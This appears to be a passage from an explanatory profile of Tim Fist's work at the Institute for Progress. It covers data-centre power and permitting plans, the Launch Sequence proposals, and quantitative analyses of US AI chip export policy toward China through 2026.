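Datta acknowledged to Frazier and colleagues that data centres can raise other customers' electricity bills. New on-site plants largely avoid this, but buying power from an existing nuclear plant takes supply away from everyone else. Opponents of one such Amazon deal have challenged it on those grounds. Priority orders for turbines and transformers have a similar drawback, because until factories expand, each unit that goes to a data centre makes some utility wait longer.

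The plan addresses local opposition less fully. Datta described some of that opposition as typical "NIMBY" (not in my back yard) complaints. The plan would mostly bypass objectors by building on federal land, where local authorities have less say, and it raises the possibility of overriding state and local zoning rules.

Datta told ChinaTalk that the aim was to speed up environmental procedure and limit lawsuits, and that agencies might still carry out reviews. The plan goes further and suggests waiving NEPA requirements altogether for some facilities, using a national security exemption from the Endangered Species Act, and classifying parts of reviews, which would make them harder to challenge in court. Fist made a better argument on the podcast, that gas is cleaner than the coal plants that might otherwise stay open. Owners were due to retire 74 of these, with 35 gigawatts of capacity,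 by the end of 2029.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) questions the focus on building in America. It favours a coalition of democracies that pools land, power and capital, and sees no need to speed up the build-out overall. Fist and Datta's main reasons for building at home were American oversight and protection against theft. Those reasons apply less to close allies than to the Gulf states that worried them most, so the two approaches are easier to combine than they appear.

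OpenAI and SoftBank had announced that Stargate, a company, would invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure within four years. When Fist spoke to Frazier and colleagues in March 2025, he understood that only about the first $100 billion was turning into actual sites. He described one in Abilene, Texas, a cluster of 100,000 chips that apparently ran on existing grid power. Fist and Datta's 5-gigawatt target was for 2030, so it is too early to judge that part of their forecast.

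### The Launch Sequence

In August 2025, IFP published *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of proposals for preparing for advanced AI. Fist wrote its foreword, *Preparing for Launch*, with IFP colleagues Tim Hwang and Tao Burga. Burga also works with Fist on chip exports.

Fist and his colleagues argue that the order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as which ones arrive. For example, AI that finds flaws in software does much less damage if defenders have already used it to repair their own systems. Companies have weak incentives to build such defences, or to develop beneficial products that are hard to profit from, such as treatments that nobody can patent. Fist and his colleagues therefore think government and philanthropy should speed up both.

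This differs from much earlier AI safety policy, which relied on restricting who could build powerful systems. The foreword still supports export controls, but as a way to gain time that the United States then has to use well. It also acknowledges that faster defence isn't always enough. Software repairs can spread quickly, but new air-cleaning equipment or vaccines would probably spread more slowly than a severe pandemic. For some biological risks, the foreword therefore still supports restrictions, such as checks on customers who order synthetic DNA.

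Three of the proposals show the range:

- *The Great Refactor* would use AI to harden widely used open-source code against memory safety flaws, mistakes in how programs handle memory that attackers can exploit.

- *Biotech's Lost Archive* would open up regulatory records of failed drugs and treatments, so that AI systems and researchers could learn from them.

- *Using X-Labs to Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*, by Watney, would adapt science funding to large AI projects, which need more shared equipment and computing than the usual small grant to one professor can buy.

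In January 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) opened the collection to anyone with a suitable idea. Applicants send a pitch of 200 to 400 words explaining why the market won't solve a problem fast enough. Advanced AI has to be central to the problem or the solution. IFP staff and outside experts help develop the best pitches into plans of under 2,000 words, usually over 8 to 14 weeks, and then look for funders and someone to lead the work. Authors get $10,000 on publication. People who only supply an idea can get $1,000 if IFP publishes a plan based on it.

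The advisers include the geneticist George Church, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, and Kathleen Fisher, who heads Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. IFP also cited the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment to AI resilience and curing diseases as a reason for the new round. IFP's ban on corporate donations covers its own budget, which leaves open whether Zaremba, who is so close to a potential funder, could influence which projects get attention.

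In the same announcement, IFP said that the X-Labs proposal had inspired a bipartisan bill and a billion-dollar programme at the National Science Foundation. It also said that a philanthropic fund based on the drug archive proposal planned to buy regulatory documents from companies. Herbie Bradley, who wrote *The Great Refactor*, had won grants to explore starting a non-profit, according to IFP, and congressional staff were drafting a bill based on a proposal for checking scientific results automatically.

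The new fund and Bradley's grants are the clearest successes, because both follow directly from particular proposals. "Inspired" is a looser claim, and IFP has an interest in making it. IFP also lists authors who are still working on their ideas, but some began well before the collection. For example, it mentions Sella Nevo for work on RAND's highest security level, but he had already led a RAND report on protecting AI models in May 2024.

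### Shorter papers

Fist's other IFP papers are mostly about what the government needs to be able to do. In June 2024 he argued for a non-profit foundation to support NIST, the standards agency that he and his CNAS co-authors had wanted to put in charge of work on chip security. Congress has created similar foundations for the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. These foundations can raise private money and often move faster than the agencies they support.

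In March 2025, Fist and Burga worked on IFP's 12 recommendations for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. IFP urged the government to improve its testing of American and foreign models' national security capabilities, attract leading AI researchers from abroad, and enforce export controls more effectively. The plan released in July backed model testing and stronger enforcement, including location verification, but left out high-skilled immigration. More than 10,000 people and organisations had sent comments, so the overlap is weak evidence of IFP's influence. A further response in June 2025 covered federal spending on AI research.

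Fist's rare earths paper came out in October 2025, shortly after China tightened export controls on these metals, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets and many electronic parts. It used Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines, as the model for a coordinated federal effort to secure supplies. Fist and Datta had already used that programme as a precedent for building data centres.

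## What has he argued about selling AI chips to China?

Since April 2025, Fist and his IFP colleagues have argued in a series of papers that the United States should sell China as little AI computing power as it can. The government has only partly followed that advice. It refused to allow sales of Nvidia's newest chips, but it lifted a ban on a weaker chip and then approved a much stronger one.

### The H20

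Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just inside the 2023 export limits, which use a measure called total processing performance. The chip performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 296 × 8 = 2,368. At 2,400 it would have needed a licence. The banned H100 performs nearly seven times as many operations.

On April 15, 2025, the Institute for Progress published *The H20 Problem*, which it lists under both Fist and Tao Burga. Its biographies describe Burga as a technology fellow who had worked on compute policy at IAPS, the think tank behind much of the chip smuggling research. *The H20 Problem* mainly argues that the export limits ignore memory speed, which often matters more than processing speed for inference (running a finished model).

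For example, a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each fills 70 gigabytes, and a chip has to read all of it from memory to write one word for one user. The H20 reads 4 terabytes a second, enough for about 57 words, while the H100 reads 3.35 terabytes, enough for 48. The H20's weaker processor could handle about 2,100 words a second, so it hardly limits the chip's speed here. A chip that serves many users at once can use each read to write a word for all of them, and in this simplified case the H100 becomes faster at around 45 users. IFP's figure of a 20 percent advantage for the H20 therefore depends on the workload.

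Inference had also become part of building models. Developers were using it to generate training data and to let models reason at length before answering.

The paper's figure of 1.3 million chips is based on a press report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s. IFP divided this by a price of about $12,000 per chip. Prices from $10,000 to $13,000 would give 1.2 to 1.6 million, so the estimate is fairly robust if the report was right. China already had about a million H20s.

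IFP argued that the orders probably broke an existing rule against supplying Chinese supercomputers. By its count, 2,700 H20s in one data centre would qualify as a supercomputer, so the buyers would have to spread their chips over almost 500 separate clusters to comply. That count uses the chip's speed in a reduced-precision format. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the limit is about 4,500 chips, but the buyers would still need almost 300 clusters. IFP had weaker evidence that Tencent had already broken the rule, based partly on published instructions that mention H20s but cover only the last stage of training.

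IFP asked BIS to stop the orders and to add memory to the export limits. According to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, Nvidia and AMD announced that same week that BIS now required licences for the H20 and similar chips. The paper is unlikely to have caused this requirement, since IFP cited reports that the government had already prepared an H20 rule.

The restriction lasted only a few months. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded Trump to drop it by arguing that China should depend on American chips. The US government took 15 percent of the sales, according to the Washington Examiner. Chinese regulators then told companies not to buy the H20.

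### The DeepSeek hearing

Fist had made the broader case for export controls a week before the H20 paper. On April 8, 2025, he testified to the research subcommittee of the House science committee about DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose cheap and capable models had startled Washington. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025), he put DeepSeek about eight months behind the best American models and noted that it trained on Nvidia chips. He called export controls "the main — and perhaps only — obstacle" to China matching the United States in AI.

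Fist also played down DeepSeek's low costs. One of its models cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable American models from eight months earlier, but across the industry the cost of a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year. That trend would cut costs by a factor of 4^(8/12), or about 2.5, over eight months, so on Fist's figures DeepSeek was still about four times more efficient than the trend would predict. An efficient lab can do more with few chips, which weakens export controls, but it also gains more from any extra chips it buys.

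Most of the testimony was about what the United States should do at home. For example, Fist wanted a federal team, perhaps at NIST, that could assess foreign models and chips before they made headlines. He told the committee that export controls were no substitute for competing.

### The Blackwell model

By October 2025 the administration was considering sales of a far more powerful chip, the B30A, from Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), by Adamson, Khan, Burga and Fist, estimated the effects.

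Saif Khan had worked on chip policy in government. According to the Institute for Progress, he had been the Commerce Secretary's main adviser on AI and a director at the National Security Council, and had advised the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He therefore knew the controls well but also had some stake in defending them.

Press reports suggested that the B30A would have half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300 at about half the price. A buyer could make up the difference by linking twice as many. Compared with an equally powerful B300 cluster, servers would cost about 1.1 times as much, networking twice as much and energy 0.8 times as much. Weighted by their shares of a cluster's cost, that gives

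0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 ≈ 1.24

so China could match an American cluster for about a quarter more money.

The authors then compared the computing power that each country would gain in 2026 under nine scenarios. These come down to one formula:

US lead = 0.75 × (P − dX) / (C + X)

P is the output of American chip companies, equivalent to 6.89 million B300s. C is Chinese output, equivalent to 167,000 B300s, and X is the number of American chips that reach China. The United States gets 75 percent of what is left and its partners get the rest. The value of d is 0 if factories can make extra chips for China, and 1 if every chip for China means one fewer for everyone else.

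| Scenario for 2026 | X | US lead, extra supply | US lead, fixed supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sales or smuggling | 0 | 31× | 31× |
| Smuggling only | 276,000 | 11.7× | 11.2× |
| Nvidia sells China 26% of planned output | 1.13 million | 4.0× | 3.3× |
| Nvidia sells China 45% | 1.95 million | 2.4× | 1.7× |
| All US chip companies sell China 45% | 3.10 million | 1.6× | China leads, 1.1× |

X matters most because C is so small. Smuggling 4 percent of American output cuts the lead from 31 to about 12, though that percentage is based on Grunewald and Fist's very uncertain estimate for 2024. Some smuggling is likely under a ban, so 12 is a fairer starting point than the 31 in the paper's summary, which has the lead falling to less than 4 with sales. Starting from 12, the smallest sales scenario cuts the lead by a factor of three rather than eight.

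Doubling Chinese output would halve the lead of 31 under a ban, but would only reduce the lead of 4.0 with sales to about 3.5. The estimate of Chinese output is the average of two forecasts for Huawei, 62,000 and 160,000, plus 50% for other Chinese companies. Output was expected to stay low because export controls deny China the best chipmaking machines, most of Huawei's chips come out defective, and China makes very little of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

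Fist told Reuters that selling China any meaningful quantity of Blackwell chips would be "functionally ending the export control regime that we have today", as Freifeld reported in *Nvidia Blackwell Chip Sales to China Would End US AI Lead*. In early November, Trump said that only the United States would get the most advanced chips, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing* (2025). There is no public evidence that IFP's figures decided the matter. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not rule out selling Blackwells in a year or two, once Nvidia had better chips, as the Washington Examiner reported in *China hawks urge caution as Bessent floats sales of top Nvidia chips*.

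### The H200 decision

Attention moved to the H200, the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper. In December 2025, the same four authors argued in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) that the H200 was still close enough to the frontier to matter. Of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters, 18 mainly used Hopper chips. They also estimated that training on H200s would cost China about 50 percent more than training on B300s.

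Nvidia advertised Blackwell systems as 30 times better than the H200 at inference. Fist and his co-authors divided this by 2 because AI companies were not yet making full use of 4-bit arithmetic, by 3.5 for better networking between H200s, and by 2.5 for the H200's lower price, which left an advantage of only about 1.7 times. The networking step is the weakest because it assumes China could link H200s in larger groups than Nvidia currently supports. Industry experts told IFP that without these larger groups, Blackwell would be 2.5 to 5 times more cost-effective at running typical large models.

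The forecast also depended heavily on the arithmetic format. A B300 is three times faster with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones, while the H200 cannot calculate in 4 bits. Without sales or smuggling, the American lead in 2026 would be 21-fold if everyone used 8-bit arithmetic and 49-fold if American companies could fully exploit 4-bit. With unlimited H200 sales, the lead would shrink to between 1.3-fold and 4.0-fold in the 8-bit case, and between 2.1-fold and 6.7-fold in the 4-bit case. At the time, no leading lab was known to get the full 4-bit speed-up when training its main models.

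The government decided the opposite, and news of its approval broke shortly after the paper came out, according to an editor's note from the Institute for Progress. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January, replacing the presumption that BIS would refuse a licence with case-by-case review. CNAS (2026) found that only the H200 and AMD's MI325X fell under both this rule and a new 25 percent tariff, which suggested that the government meant to approve those two chips.

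The rule does cap shipments of each chip to China at half of what American customers have bought for use at home. IFP put that limit at up to a million chips, while AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* put it as high as two million. A million H200s can do about as much 8-bit arithmetic as 400,000 B300s. Adding them to China's supply would cut the 21-fold lead to about eightfold, a serious reduction but much smaller than in the scenarios with unlimited sales.

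### Whether American buyers lose out

Exporters also have to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or use up factory capacity that American customers need. BIS gave no method for checking this, so the Institute for Progress proposed one in March 2026. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) separates chips Nvidia already had from chips it would still have to make.

Nvidia had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, but few buyers still wanted them. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. IFP conceded that there was only weak public evidence that exporting this stock would deprive American buyers of chips. Some American buyers might still want them at $27,000 each, the price Chinese customers were reportedly paying, since online prices in the United States were $30,000 to $34,000.

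New production is different because the factories were full. An H200 needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a Blackwell B200 needs eight of the same type. The memory for 100,000 H200s could therefore go into 75,000 B200s, each about 2.3 times as fast:

0.75 × 2.3 ≈ 1.7

The United States would lose about 1.7 units of computing power for every unit China gained. This is an upper bound, since it assumes that nobody can make more memory. But Nvidia's conduct supports the point that making chips for China leaves less capacity for American customers. When it paused H200 production in early March to wait for Beijing to approve imports, it reportedly used the capacity to make its next generation of chips for American customers. Huang said later that month that production was restarting.

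### The case for selling

Supporters of sales focus on the long-term effects. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argued that sales take revenue from Chinese chipmakers, fund American research and keep China's leading AI companies reliant on American technology. By the same logic, it opposed the government's 25 percent fee. A ban gives Huawei a large market without American competition, and Chinese developers then write their software for Huawei's chips and help improve them. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) likewise warned that a ban would push China to develop its own chips more effectively and eventually weaken American leadership.

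Fist and his co-authors replied that Huawei was limited by production, not demand. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, American sales take few customers from it and mostly add to China's total supply. They also expected Beijing to reserve part of the market for Chinese chips whatever Washington did. To hold Huawei back, they would tighten controls on chipmaking machines and memory. CNAS (2025) also questioned the dependence argument, since a chip is a one-off purchase and its owner can switch to other software later.

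The reply about production is strong for the next year or two, but gets weaker as Chinese factories improve. In their December paper, Fist and his co-authors cited a forecast that Huawei's manufacturer would raise its output of processor dies, the main part of an AI chip, about 2.75-fold during 2026. That fits poorly with their October view that Huawei's output would stay fairly flat, though a shortage of memory could still limit the number of finished chips. They also acknowledged that a complete ban might lead Beijing to give Huawei's chips to labs such as DeepSeek, whose engineers could improve the software. They replied that Beijing was already pushing DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips.

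Events in early 2026 mostly supported IFP's position. By January, Chinese customers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, so domestic chips were not meeting demand. Yet Nvidia had to wait for Beijing's permission to deliver them, which suggests that offering American chips doesn't make China give up on developing its own. These events don't show whether a decade of steady sales would slow Huawei.

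The revenue argument is also weak for new chips, because Nvidia can sell those elsewhere, but it is stronger for the old stock. Selling 700,000 H200s at $27,000 each would bring in about $19 billion.

Much of the disagreement depends on how soon AI becomes extremely powerful. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* says that a short-term lead in computing power is worth much more if superintelligence is close. Fist and Khan have since written about the pace of AI in a two-part guest post on the blog Noahpinion, which had appeared by August 2026. The second part, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with colleagues, says that rapid progress towards fully automated AI research "has empirical support". People who expect such progress soon have more reason to limit chip sales now.

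### Exports to other countries

IFP is much keener on selling American AI outside China. In March 2026 it published *America's AI Exports Program*, which lists Fist as an author and gives advice on a government programme that promotes such exports. IFP recommended counting cloud services run by American companies as exports. A company that sells chips outright gives up the oversight of customers that Fist and his co-authors had proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud*, but one that sells cloud services can keep it. IFP wanted the programme to concentrate on countries where American and Chinese companies were competing, such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia.

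It also recommended letting American companies apply without forming a consortium. But two weeks later the Department of Commerce (2026) invited proposals from "industry-led consortia".

Chinese companies could get around the chip controls by using data centres abroad. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance that selling advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries requires a licence, according to FDD (2026), a national security think tank in Washington. The guidance let companies keep using chips they already had.

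On November 16, BIS issued a broader rule, which it said was meant to stop companies from getting around the controls through remote access to data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that exporters and data centres must now check whether anyone in an arms-embargoed country, such as China, directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The rule addresses the same gap as *Governing Through the Cloud*, but there is no sign that BIS drew on that paper.

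The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk of diversion. IFP had wanted to win over two of these countries. The rule exempts qualifying US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). American cloud companies may therefore find it easier to expand there than local chip buyers will, which is close to the arrangement IFP preferred. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get the new licences, until about mid-February 2027.
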